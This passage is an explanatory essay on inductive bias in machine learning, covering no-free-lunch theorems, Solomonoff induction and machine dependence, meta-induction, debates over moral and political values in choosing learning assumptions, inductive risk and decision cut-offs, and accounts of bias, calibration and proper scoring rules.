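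Lattimore and Hutter proved that if problems follow this prior, some learner does better than chance on unseen cases, though they called the result "extremely weak". They also studied a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its training examples. If the examples are a small random part of a large, easily described set, the learner's error rate on the rest is at most about 2*K*/*m*, where *K* is the complexity of the true rule and *m* is the number of examples. For a 200-bit rule and 10,000 examples, the bound is 4 percent. This formula omits constants that they estimate at around 100 to 500. Adding 500 to the numerator raises the bound to 9 percent. With only 500 examples, the bound would exceed 100 percent and so place no limit on the error rate.

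The examples also have to be varied. In one of their illustrations, the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits these examples is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight strings.

Whether the problems people care about have short descriptions is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested it by using neural networks to compress data. A model that predicts labels well can be used to store them in less space, by giving likely labels short codes. This saves space overall only if the model takes up less space than it saves. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the networks compressed the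 labels to well below their uncompressed length. This almost never happens with random labels. They proved that a model of limited size can't predict a large enough set of random labels appreciably better than guessing.

They next tested whether a network built for one kind of data also suits others. They turned tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on them. Convolutional networks are designed to find local patterns in photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, but the network still predicted new rows well. A bound based on how far they could compress the trained network accounted for most of its performance.

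Language models showed a similar preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues built number sequences from formulas that contain only the number 2, the position *i*, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights, tended to produce strings that repeat a short pattern.

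A preference for simplicity can also replace some choices that engineers make by hand. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does better than ViT, a large one, on small datasets and worse on large ones. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two and added a penalty for relying on ViT. The combination worked well on both kinds of dataset, so nobody had to choose a network based on the amount of data.

These experiments give good reason to expect neural networks to work on many ordinary problems. But the researchers had to choose what would count as simple. In the test of random GPT-2, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 is among the simplest, because it repeats a pattern of two digits. In the formula language, two operations are enough to produce 0, 3, 8, 15 but not 0, 1, 0, 1. Most people would probably call the alternating sequence simpler, but that is because they think in terms of repetition.

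### Ten zeros on two machines

Neth (2022) shows in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* how the choice of machine can reverse a prediction. A learner has seen ten zeros and has to predict the eleventh digit. One explanation is that the sequence is all zeros, and another is that it is ten zeros followed only by ones.

Suppose machine A has basic instructions for printing 0 and for printing 1. Machine B has two different ones. Its first prints 0 in the first ten places and 1 in every later place, and its second does the opposite. On machine A, "ten zeros, then ones" takes a longer program because it has to count to ten and switch. On machine B, "all zeros" takes the longer program, since it has to use the first instruction ten times and then change to the second. With illustrative lengths of 5 and 15 bits, the weights are:

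| Sequence | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1/32 | 1/32,768 |
| Ten zeros, then ones | 1/32,768 | 1/32 |

If these were the only programs, a learner using machine A would give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of another zero, and one using machine B would give the same odds in favor of a one. Both explanations fit the ten zeros perfectly, so the evidence does not change their relative weights. Whether machine B seems contrived depends on the terms used to describe the world. It seems contrived to us because its instructions refer to the tenth place, but in machine B's terms, the instructions for printing plain zeros would have to do so instead. Goodman made the same point about "green" and "grue".

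Defenders answer with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines, there is a constant *c* such that every string's complexity on one is within *c* bits of its complexity on the other. This is because machine A can run a fixed-length interpreter for machine B. Adding this interpreter to the front of any program for B gives a program for A with the same output. The same works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

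With enough data, the constant becomes negligible. If the sequence is all zeros, the learner with machine B assigns the eleventh zero a probability of 1 in 1,025 and loses about ten bits, but it predicts correctly from then on. That loss averages 0.9 bits per digit over eleven digits and 0.00001 over a million.

This argument fixes the two machines first and then lets the sequence grow. But people usually have a fixed amount of data and have to choose a machine, and then, as Sterkenburg notes, the two complexities can differ by any amount. A critic can always build a machine whose instructions switch after the last digit anyone has seen. Lattimore and Hutter admit that the choice matters for their sixteen strings, but add that the problem disappears for sets of more than 1,000 if the machine is a "natural" one. The theorem doesn't define "natural", so they are relying on a judgment about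 which machines are natural.

Developers have only finite data when they train a model on human ratings. The ratings on inheritance tax and the shape of the Earth fitted both a rule about values and a rule about party disagreement, just as the ten zeros fitted both programs. Which rule the model adopts depends on which is easier for it to represent, and that depends on its design and earlier training.

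### Simplicity relative to what is already known

The most recent defence, by Ebtekar and colleagues (September 2026), gives up on absolute simplicity. They accept that program length depends on the language and that every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language. They agree with much of what Goldblum and colleagues found, but ask what the low complexity is relative to. They propose a bias towards methods that are *accessible*, meaning that the learner can obtain them with a short instruction, given everything it already has.

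*Hamlet* is a long text, but someone with an internet connection can get it with one short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues call the learner's existing information its vantage point. In the formal version, the universal machine has a second input that holds this information, which programs can look up. A program that needs a trained neural network can then give the network's address instead of containing the network.

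They prove that if a rival predictor has a lower total loss on some data, the difference is at most the information the rival contains about those data that is not in the stock, plus a constant. So a rival can do much better only if it already contains some of that missing information. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such a rival from the stock alone. These results mean that no realistic alternative would be much better, but they don't guarantee accurate predictions.

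Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a theory of why general-purpose AI models generalize will need this kind of mathematics. They say the evidence that real networks resemble their ideal learner is preliminary. In one study they cite, random settings of a wide network's parameters favoured functions that a much narrower network could also compute. In another, a network trained on the output of random programs learned to approximate Solomonoff's predictions.

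Their theorem identifies a best bias for each stock of information, but the people who build a system decide what that stock contains. If it includes the instructions of both machines in the ten-zeros example, describing each sequence takes five bits plus the address of its machine, and the prediction depends on which address is shorter. Two companies that gave their systems different newspaper archives would likewise have different ideal predictors. Each could correctly claim that its system was close to the best possible predictor given its archive.

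### When learners come to agree

A defender of objectivity could allow people to start from different biases, as long as evidence brings them together. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when this happens. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads. One person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it has two heads, and another puts the chance at 90 percent. After ten heads in a row, the first person's figure rises to 99.1 percent and the second's to 99.99 percent.

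A third person who starts out certain that the coin is fair will still be certain after ten thousand heads. The theorem therefore requires that neither person give probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. Both must also see the same evidence and update by the rules of probability. Even then, agreement is certain only in the sense that each person gives it probability 1, and the theorem gives no limit on how long they will take to get close.

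Solomonoff's priors for different machines meet the condition, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. Real systems have to use computable approximations, and Neth shows that these may not meet it. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Then at least one of the two priors assigns some probability to the two moving towards total disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. Supporters of Solomonoff induction can answer objections to the choice of machine by pointing to convergence, and the objection that nobody can compute the prior by pointing to approximations, but Neth's result makes it hard to give both answers at once.

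Sterkenburg adds that for any computable learner, someone can define a universal machine on which that learner counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Telling developers to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules out no computable learner. He thinks developers would do better to study which inductive biases their systems have and what kinds of data those biases suit.

### General rules and particular models

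Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that giving every possible problem equal weight is not neutral, though it may seem to express no opinion about the world. They cite an observation by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz about endless sequences of zeros and ones. Someone who gives equal probability to all strings of the same length holds strong opinions about the world, because they are certain in advance that half the digits will be ones in the long run and that no program generates the sequence.

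Wolpert defended weighting all problems equally by arguing that, among all the possible weightings, as many favour one learner as favour another. But this counts the weightings equally, which needs as much defence as weighting the problems equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify assuming equal weights, and that his critics don't have to propose a better distribution over all possible problems. They think such a distribution has no clear meaning unless it represents somebody's degrees of belief.

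They instead defend the general learning rule, as distinct from the model someone gives it. Learning theory bounds the error of the rule that picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training examples. If there are *H* candidates and *n* examples drawn independently from the same source, the chosen candidate's expected error rate exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(ln *H*/2*n*). With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 1.9 percentage points. A rule that picks the candidate with the most errors ends up equally close to the worst one. Similarly, cross-validation approaches the best of the methods it compares, and Wolpert's anti-cross-validation approaches the worst.

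A researcher can defend the choice of candidates by citing earlier findings, but those depended on assumptions too, and the chain of justification has no obvious end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have escaped Hume's problem, but they draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought Hume had made a logical error. Every inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inferences need the same one, just as every person has a mother but not the same mother. If Sober is right, there may be no need for a single neutral bias behind all successful learning.

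Local assumptions are easier to examine than a general principle that nature is uniform. For example, a cook can ask whether the taste of oatmeal depends on at most one feature. Sterkenburg (2025) addresses the separate question of whether moral and political values should also influence the choice of assumptions.

Language models fit this scheme less well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that in deep learning it is hard to separate the method from the model. Engineers choose an architecture, an optimizer and a body of text, but nobody lists the rules the network might learn, so critics have no explicit list to dispute.

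### Following the best record

Schurz proposed a way to justify induction without assuming anything about the world. Hans Reichenbach had earlier hoped to show that induction will succeed if any method can, even though nobody can prove that it will. Schurz applied this idea to choosing among prediction methods, which he calls meta-induction. A meta-inductivist tracks how well other methods predict and relies most on those with the best records.

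Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights, and one gives rain a 90 percent chance while the other gives it 20 percent. If it rains, the meta-inductivist multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to rain, then rescales the weights to 82 and 18 percent. The meta-inductivist's next forecast is the average of theirs, using these new weights. With eight forecasters, the meta-inductivist's total log loss is never more than log₂ 8, or three bits, above that of the best forecaster, and each doubling of the number of forecasters raises this limit by one bit. The limit holds for every possible sequence of weather, even one chosen by an adversary.

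The guarantee covers only the methods in the pool. If all eight forecasters are poor, the meta-inductivist will be poor too, and a forecaster with the best record so far may fail tomorrow. Nobody can avoid this by including every computable method, because the combination would no longer be computable. Ebtekar and colleagues adopt Schurz's answer that people have no reason to regret losing to methods they could never have used. This seems right as a defence of a forecaster, but someone still has to decide which of the available methods to include.

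Meta-induction also needs outcomes to score predictions against. A weather forecaster finds out each evening whether it rained, but a chatbot that sets out the arguments about inheritance tax gets no comparable result. Its developer could use human raters' approval as the score, but the system would then learn to predict approval, and the choice of raters would affect what it learned.

The claim that a system "uses the neutral inductive bias" fails this reference's working test. Solomonoff's prior is the best candidate for the standard, but it defines a single standard only once someone chooses a universal Turing machine, and even then no system can compute it. The claim that "over these 10,000 forecasts, the system lost at most three bits more than the best of these eight methods" meets all three of the test's conditions. A developer who can show this has given a sound reason to prefer the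 system to most of its rivals, and anyone who suspects a slant can examine the eight methods and propose a ninth.

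## Whether the choice of inductive bias brings in moral and political values

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs assumptions, but they don't show that those assumptions are political. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing these assumptions always brings in moral and political values.

Philosophers disagreed about the role of moral and political values in science long before they disagreed about it in machine learning. According to the value-free ideal, these values may influence what a scientist studies, who funds the work and how people use the results, but should not influence the judgement of whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus against the ideal among specialist philosophers, though defences of it keep appearing. If scientists cannot meet the ideal, programs that learn from data may fail to meet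 it for the same reasons.

### From assumptions to values

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, cites a 2018 survey in which 40 percent of respondents believed that programs can make decisions without human bias. She sets aside the easy grounds for doubt, such as data that record past discrimination and engineers under pressure to make a profit. She asks instead whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could build a value-free program for use in the real world. Her argument that nobody could do so has roughly five steps:

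1. A finite body of data fits many incompatible generalizations.
2. To choose among them, a learner needs assumptions that the data do not supply.
3. Someone has to choose those assumptions. To keep the choice value-free, they would have to rely only on epistemic values, meaning standards that help people find the truth, such as accuracy.
4. Nobody can separate epistemic values cleanly from moral and political ones.
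5. So moral and political values help determine the assumptions, and through them what the learner concludes.

The oatmeal example showed why a learner needs assumptions, so the dispute is mainly about epistemic values. The usual list of these values comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In 1962 Kuhn argued that scientists can judge a method only by the standards of their own school of thought, and critics called him a relativist. In 1977 he answered them with five standards that scientists of any school could share: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He knew that these can conflict. For example, a curve through every data point fits better than a straight line but is less simple.

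Defenders of the value-free ideal treated Kuhn's list as the values a scientist may use, so the philosopher Heather Douglas suggested a more accurate name for the ideal, the "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference ideal".

### The belief that machine learning needs no theory

Some scientists think machine learning lets them work without assumptions. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this the "theory-free ideal", where "theory" includes any prior idea of what the data are about. In 2019 the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard method as searching a large data set for patterns without considering where the data came from or what scientists already know. One researcher told interviewers that the data now determine the hypothesis.

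AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, is probably the most celebrated use of machine learning in science, and its designers used a great deal of theory. Along with the protein's own sequence, they gave it the sequences of related proteins, because two parts of a protein that are far apart in its sequence but tend to change together over evolution may touch when it folds. They also gave it known structures of similar proteins and penalised predictions that violated the geometry of chemical bonds.

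Andrews contrasts this with a popular method for studying which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists take data that can have hundreds of thousands of dimensions, compress it to a few dozen, then to two, and look for groups of cells in the resulting plot. Supporters recommend the method as free of human preconceptions. When the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a known shape, the plot hid it and showed groups that did not exist.

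One success and one failure can't show how often neglect of theory leads to bad science. But flattening so many dimensions into two always distorts some of the distances between cells, and the software's settings affect which ones. Researchers who believe they have assumed nothing are unlikely to check those settings.

Inference can require theory without requiring moral or political values. For example, a biologist who infers that two parts of a protein touch uses theory but doesn't take a side on how people should live. Andrews takes no position on the value-free ideal.

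### An attempt to prove it with mathematics

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, used a no-free-lunch theorem to try to show that choosing a learner's assumptions involves moral and political values. Earlier philosophers had mostly relied on case studies, many of them from politically charged fields. In a summary of her argument, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, she notes two objections to this approach: the cases may show only that scientists are imperfect, or that values matter only in fields with practical consequences. A theorem about every possible learner would avoid both objections.

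The averaged theorem implies that all ways of choosing a hypothesis do equally well if we assume nothing about the problem. Dotan concludes that accuracy alone can't favour one theory over another. The theorem also casts doubt on the epistemic reason for valuing simplicity and breadth of scope, which is that they are supposed to lead to true theories. She considers moral and political values the natural additional basis for choosing between theories.

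Another objection to the theorem's equal weighting of problems is that what counts as equal depends on how someone describes the options. If the options for a bowl of oatmeal are "tasty" and "not tasty", equal weights give "tasty" a probability of one half. If they are "tasty", "bland" and "burnt", that probability falls to one third, although the oatmeal is the same. However, Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025) that Dotan doesn't need equal weights, only the weaker claim that learners require some assumption, which the worst-case theorem also supports.

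Dotan's last step is harder to defend. If the evidence doesn't favour any hypothesis, a political value doesn't make one more likely to be true. A wish for equality gives no more reason to expect tasty oatmeal than a love of simplicity does. Scientists could choose just as well by tossing a coin. Dotan argues that values remain essential when scientists consider only some of the possible problems, as they do in practice. But scientists can then use what they know about the subject to choose among hypotheses, so values are no longer the only possible basis for the choice.

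### Longino's rival list

The philosopher Helen Longino took a different route in the 1990s. She drew up a second list of virtues from the work of feminist scholars:

- fit with the evidence
- novelty
- room for different kinds of things, instead of one standard kind
- attention to complex interactions
- usefulness for human needs
- wide distribution of power

Parts of this list conflict with Kuhn's. He wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted ones, while novelty requires them to differ. If the accepted theories in a field have ignored women, insisting on consistency will tend to preserve the omission, while insisting on novelty will tend to correct it.

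One of the two arguments Johnson finds here is about justification. Anyone who prefers Kuhn's list to Longino's needs a reason, and if that reason is social or political, the preference is too. An engineer may choose a model with few parameters because it is simple, or a flexible one because it can represent varied cases. To justify either choice, the engineer will soon have to explain what the program is for and who will use it. The engineer also cannot defend purely epistemic standards by appealing to those same standards, just as nobody can justify induction by induction.

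The other argument is about the content of the values. Even an engineer who sincerely wants only simplicity may reproduce a social arrangement, because society influences what seems simple. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in how the two sexes metabolise the drug. About twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. The trial researchers had kept things simple by treating the male body as the standard. Johnson compares simplicity to a postcode, which looks harmless in a data set but can stand in for race.

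The Ambien case is good evidence that social habits influence which simplifications people fail to test. It is weaker evidence that epistemic and political values are inseparable, because the single dose was inaccurate as well as unfair. A researcher who cared only about accuracy would still have had reason to test it separately on women. Similarly, an engineer may want consistency with accepted theories because those theories have passed many tests, a reason unrelated to gender.

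Longino's side could answer that accuracy is always accuracy for some group. If 80 percent of the people in a trial are men, a dose that suits only men is right for 80 percent of the participants. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the errors matter to the women who take the drug.

### Assumptions as beliefs about the subject

Sterkenburg objects that Johnson infers values from assumptions too quickly and leaves out the ordinary reasons engineers have for what they build. He does not claim that machine learning is value-free.

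He first sets aside a sense in which the conclusion is trivially true. Everyone who starts a machine learning project wants something, so values are among the causes of every later decision. The interesting question is whether values are the *reasons* for a decision, which can mean either the reasons that actually motivated someone or the reasons that would justify the decision. A politician who owns a nursing home may vote for better care for the elderly to make money, although there are good public reasons for the same vote.

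An inductive assumption can simply be a belief about the subject. Suppose a chemist finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form. If the chemist already believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, one sample is enough to conclude that other samples very probably have the same form. Sterkenburg sees no need to treat such a belief as a value, so the argument that epistemic and political values are inseparable does not obviously apply to it.

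Johnson could reply that the belief about crystals also needs support, and that the chain of reasons must end somewhere. She suggests that the decision to stop asking for reasons is practical and so depends on values. Sterkenburg answers that if Hume was right, no inductive assumption has an ultimate justification. Moral and political values can't supply one either, because that would solve Hume's problem. It also doesn't follow that engineers actively decide where to stop. A chemist, for example, may never have decided where the justification for chemistry ends.

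This defence works best when the subject is not a person. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, separates the basic assumption that the future will resemble the past from further assumptions about the respects in which it will. Most ethical criticism has been about the further assumptions, but Ratti argues that the basic one can erode people's agency. Assuming that a salt will crystallise as before does the salt no harm, but a program built on the assumption that a defendant will behave as similar defendants did leaves that person less room to change. Johnson notes a related dilemma. A program that extends the patterns of an unjust past helps preserve them, while one that ignores them predicts the present badly.

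### A machine that reads zip codes

Sterkenburg tests his account on one of the earliest practical neural networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to recognise handwritten digits. Each input was a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels, and the network had to label it with a digit from 0 to 9.

The data were digits from zip codes on letters that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. LeCun's group had to judge whether these were representative enough, and reported that the program made mistakes on styles of writing absent from its training data. If few people in Buffalo put a bar through a 7, for example, letters from people who do might be misrouted more often. The choice of data can therefore make the program less useful to some people than to others, even if nobody intended that. The wish to automate mail sorting, and so replace the people who did it, was not purely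 epistemic either.

The architecture is better evidence for Sterkenburg, because the group's politics had no obvious bearing on the reasons for choosing it. The group used a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image. They chose it because people can recognise a digit by combining local features such as edges, a detector that is useful in one corner is probably useful in another, and a slightly shifted 3 is still a 3. It also needs fewer weights. A unit connected to every pixel needs 256, while a detector that covers a patch of five by five pixels needs 25 and can reuse them everywhere. Having fewer weights to learn made the network more likely to generalize correctly.

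The loss function, which measures how wrong the network is during training, is a mixed case. The natural measure is the number of misread digits, but training adjusts the weights in tiny steps, and a tiny step usually leaves that number unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the step helped. The group instead used the average squared difference between the network's ten outputs and the correct ones. The two measures can disagree, because a network that gets every digit right by a narrow margin may have a larger squared error than one that gets most digits right by a wide margin and misreads a few. The group chose squared error because it was workable, not because it was the uniquely correct measure of accuracy.

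Both measures also treat every misread digit alike. When a sorting machine misreads a zip code, an error in the first digit may send the letter across the country, while an error in the last may send it only to the next town. Whoever designs a loss function has to decide whether that difference matters.

Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as moral and political values. He concedes that his focus on the learning step is narrow, since decisions about the purpose, the data and the loss function affect one another. He concludes that both epistemic and non-epistemic reasons are present, and that critics will find the non-epistemic ones more easily if they do not treat everything as political.

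His account is harder to apply to a chatbot trained on human ratings. An engineer's beliefs about handwriting can be right or wrong because the person who addressed the envelope meant to write a particular digit. No comparable fact determines whether a rating of a political answer is right.

### How sure is sure enough

Sterkenburg sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument against the value-free ideal. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence has to be. For example, a manufacturer should want more evidence that its seat-belt buckles work than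 that its trouser-belt buckles do.

Johnson gives a similar pair of examples for machine learning. A program that detects people with 75 percent accuracy may be good enough to switch on office lights, but not to stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

Decision theory gives this argument a formula. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to order a follow-up test for a patient who has a disease with probability *p*. Let *C*_FP be the cost of a false positive, a needless test, and *C*_FN the cost of a false negative, a missed case. Correct decisions cost nothing. Ordering the test then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, and not ordering it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN. Ordering the test is cheaper when

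*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off for testing is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. With a hundred patients who each have a 20 percent chance of disease, a doctor who tests them all will order about 80 needless tests, which is 80 units of harm if each false alarm counts as one. A doctor who waits for a probability above one half will test nobody and miss about 20 cases, which is 180 units.

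A cut-off of one half may look neutral, but it is correct only if the two mistakes are equally bad. No amount of medical data will show how many needless tests are as bad as one missed cancer. The costs may also fall on different people. If a court overestimates the danger from a defendant, the defendant loses their freedom, while if it underestimates the danger, someone else may become a victim. (Whether errors should also fall equally on different groups is a question about fairness criteria, which the next section takes up.)

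"The program flags patients objectively" is not a well-defined target under the working test until someone supplies the cut-off, as in "the program flags every patient whose estimated probability exceeds 0.1."

Douglas extended Rudner's argument by pointing to scientists' authority. Because the public and officials act on what scientists tell them, scientists have a duty to consider the consequences of being wrong. Johnson thinks this applies at least as strongly to learning programs, since one program may affect far more people than one scientist does.

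If values have a legitimate role, people may abuse it. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, defends the value-free ideal on this ground. He argues that anyone who abandons it must accept some bad practices as legitimate science, including some that contributed to the replication crisis, in which many published results failed when other researchers repeated the studies. An AI company could similarly claim that its commercial interests had merely filled a gap in the evidence. Douglas's answer is that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not count as evidence. In the formula, the costs may move the cut-off but must not change *p*.

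### Leaving the decision to others

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Weather forecasters do this. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, a builder with a cut-off of 10 percent will postpone pouring concrete, while a walker with a cut-off of 50 percent will go out. The forecaster does not need to know how bad rain would be for either of them. A forecaster who announced only "rain" or "no rain" would be choosing one cut-off for both.

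Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 percent, and may be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. That seems right about an ideal reasoner, whose probabilities follow from a prior and the evidence. But real analysts have to build a model first, and two reasonable models may put a patient's risk at 0.08 and 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.1, the choice of model determines whether the patient gets the test. Sterkenburg adds that Jeffrey himself saw great difficulties in the view that scientists should only report probabilities.

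Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a person to the ideal reasoner. But she points out that most learning programs go on to classify, as a spam filter does when it sorts messages into folders. Even a program that only reports a score may affect people's decisions. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker describes the score as the first of five steps and leaves the later ones to people, but Johnson cites evidence that such scores sway judges.

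### What a chatbot still has to choose

A chatbot can follow Jeffrey's advice on some political questions. If a user asks whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs, the model can give a range of estimates with its confidence in them. A user who worries most about unemployment and one who worries most about low pay can then each decide how likely job losses must be before they oppose the increase. This is better than a yes-or-no answer, provided that the probabilities are accurate.

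But the model also has to select which probabilities to report. A minimum wage may affect jobs, hours, prices, profits, training and child poverty, and few people would read an answer that covered everything. Leaving an effect out can do harm too, so the formula applies again. Suppose one user in 200 has a condition that makes a common painkiller dangerous. A warning is worth including if leaving it out when someone needs it is more than 199 times as bad as showing it to someone who doesn't. Nearly everyone would include the warning. With a tax cut, people disagree about how bad each omission would be. Supporters may think the worst omission would be its effect on growth, while opponents may think it would be its effect on public services.

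Reporting probabilities can also mislead. If a model answered that the Earth is *very probably* round, many readers would infer real doubt. The model therefore needs a cut-off above which it drops the qualification and states the claim as fact, and other cut-offs for words such as "likely" and "possible".

Some word choices do not depend on probability. In the United States, "estate tax" and "death tax" are names for the same tax, so no evidence about its effects could show which name is correct. Opponents of the tax prefer "death tax". A chatbot can explain this to the user, but it still has to choose a name for the tax.

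## What "unbiased" means once a standard is named

A critic who calls "death tax" a biased name needs a standard to judge it by. If the standard is the wording of the law, a chatbot that writes "death tax" departs from it, because the federal tax code uses "estate tax". If the standard is the name most voters recognise, a survey could settle the matter, and might show that the name is "death tax". Each standard gives a definite answer, though the answers may differ.

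### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that objectionable biases are systematic departures from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Kishore's 2024 review of the book gives the example of an Uber driver who cancels every booking from a black woman. The cancellations are systematic and violate a moral norm against discrimination. A driver who cancelled bookings at random would be unreliable but not biased. Kelly also recognises a blameless sense of "bias", as when a biased coin departs from the standard set by a fair one.

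This account explains why people accused of bias so often make the same accusation in return. If two people accept different norms, each thinks the other departs from the correct norm. Kelly thinks it also explains why people rarely find bias in themselves, since they check their conduct against their own norms and find that it conforms.

Some systematic departures don't look like biases. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, mentions someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a basketball referee who always blames the attacker for a kind of collision that the rules blame on the defender. The referee makes this mistake equally often against both teams, so he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly defends his account against such examples by saying that he is sharpening a messy concept for theoretical use, so the account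 may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer replies that it would also count habitual errors in logic as biases, which is more than a marginal difference.

An unbiased referee has no tendency to favour one team. Kelly observes that typical biases break a symmetry by treating like cases differently. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, build on this observation by defining a bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They prefer this to "deviation from a standard", which would make every crime a bias.

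Many biases are harmless under this definition. Hospital records contain more cases of prostate cancer among men than among women, and records without that difference would be wrong. Waters and Honenberger consider a bias unacceptable only if it makes a system inaccurate, treats people unfairly, or violates a sound ideal of reasoning, such as the rules of probability.

Finding a broken symmetry is therefore not enough to show that a program is unfair. Waters and Honenberger accept a program that gives more false alarms about prostate cancer to men than to women, but reject one that gives more false alarms about future crime to black defendants than to white defendants. Both programs have unequal false alarm rates, so the different verdicts must come from a norm about who may fairly bear which errors. Symmetrical treatment can also be bad, since a chatbot could be unbiased between political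 parties by insulting all their supporters equally.

Philosophers still disagree about what "bias" means. Johnson defends a rival account that treats all biases as inductive biases, in both people and programs. For example, human vision assumes that light comes from above, which is why a shaded circle on a flat page can look like a bump. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical biases are not best understood this way. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a blameless sense at all. Developers don't need to resolve this dispute, because even Johnson's account needs a further theory of what makes some biases bad. They have to name the norm a system's bias violates before they can call it a fault.

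### Standards that give definite verdicts

A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from fixed rules. Two people who run the same checker on the same file get the same result, whatever they think of the theorem. But people first have to choose the axioms and definitions. In Lean's main mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so the checker accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. People also have to state the right theorem. If a programmer only requires a sorting program to output numbers in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and outputs an empty list would pass, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

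A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Someone has to choose which events to count and how to group them. Suppose that days with a 70 percent forecast turn out rainy 90 percent of the time in winter and 50 percent of the time in summer. With equal numbers of such days in each season, the forecasts are calibrated over the year but not within either season. Calibration also doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a dry day for a picnic.

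A scoring rule measures each forecast against what happened, which lets it reward forecasters for telling such days apart. The Brier score is (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that the chance is *q* but reports *r*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

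The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *r* = *q*, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.25 for 50 percent and 0.30 for 100 percent.

Some reasonable-looking rules are improper. If the score were the distance between *r* and *y*, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

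Several rules are proper, however, and they can rank forecasters differently. Suppose five events all happen. One forecaster gave each a 55 percent chance, while another was certain of four and gave the fifth a 1 percent chance. Their total Brier scores are 1.01 and 0.98, so the second forecaster wins. Under log loss, another proper rule, the totals are 4.3 and 6.6 bits, so the first forecaster wins. The choice between these rules depends on how much one confident mistake should count against an otherwise excellent record.

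### Why the unbiased estimate may not be the best one

An estimator, or rule for working out an unknown quantity from a sample, is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. People have to choose the quantity and the population before this definition can be applied. An unbiased poll of all adults may be a biased estimate of an election result, since many adults don't vote.

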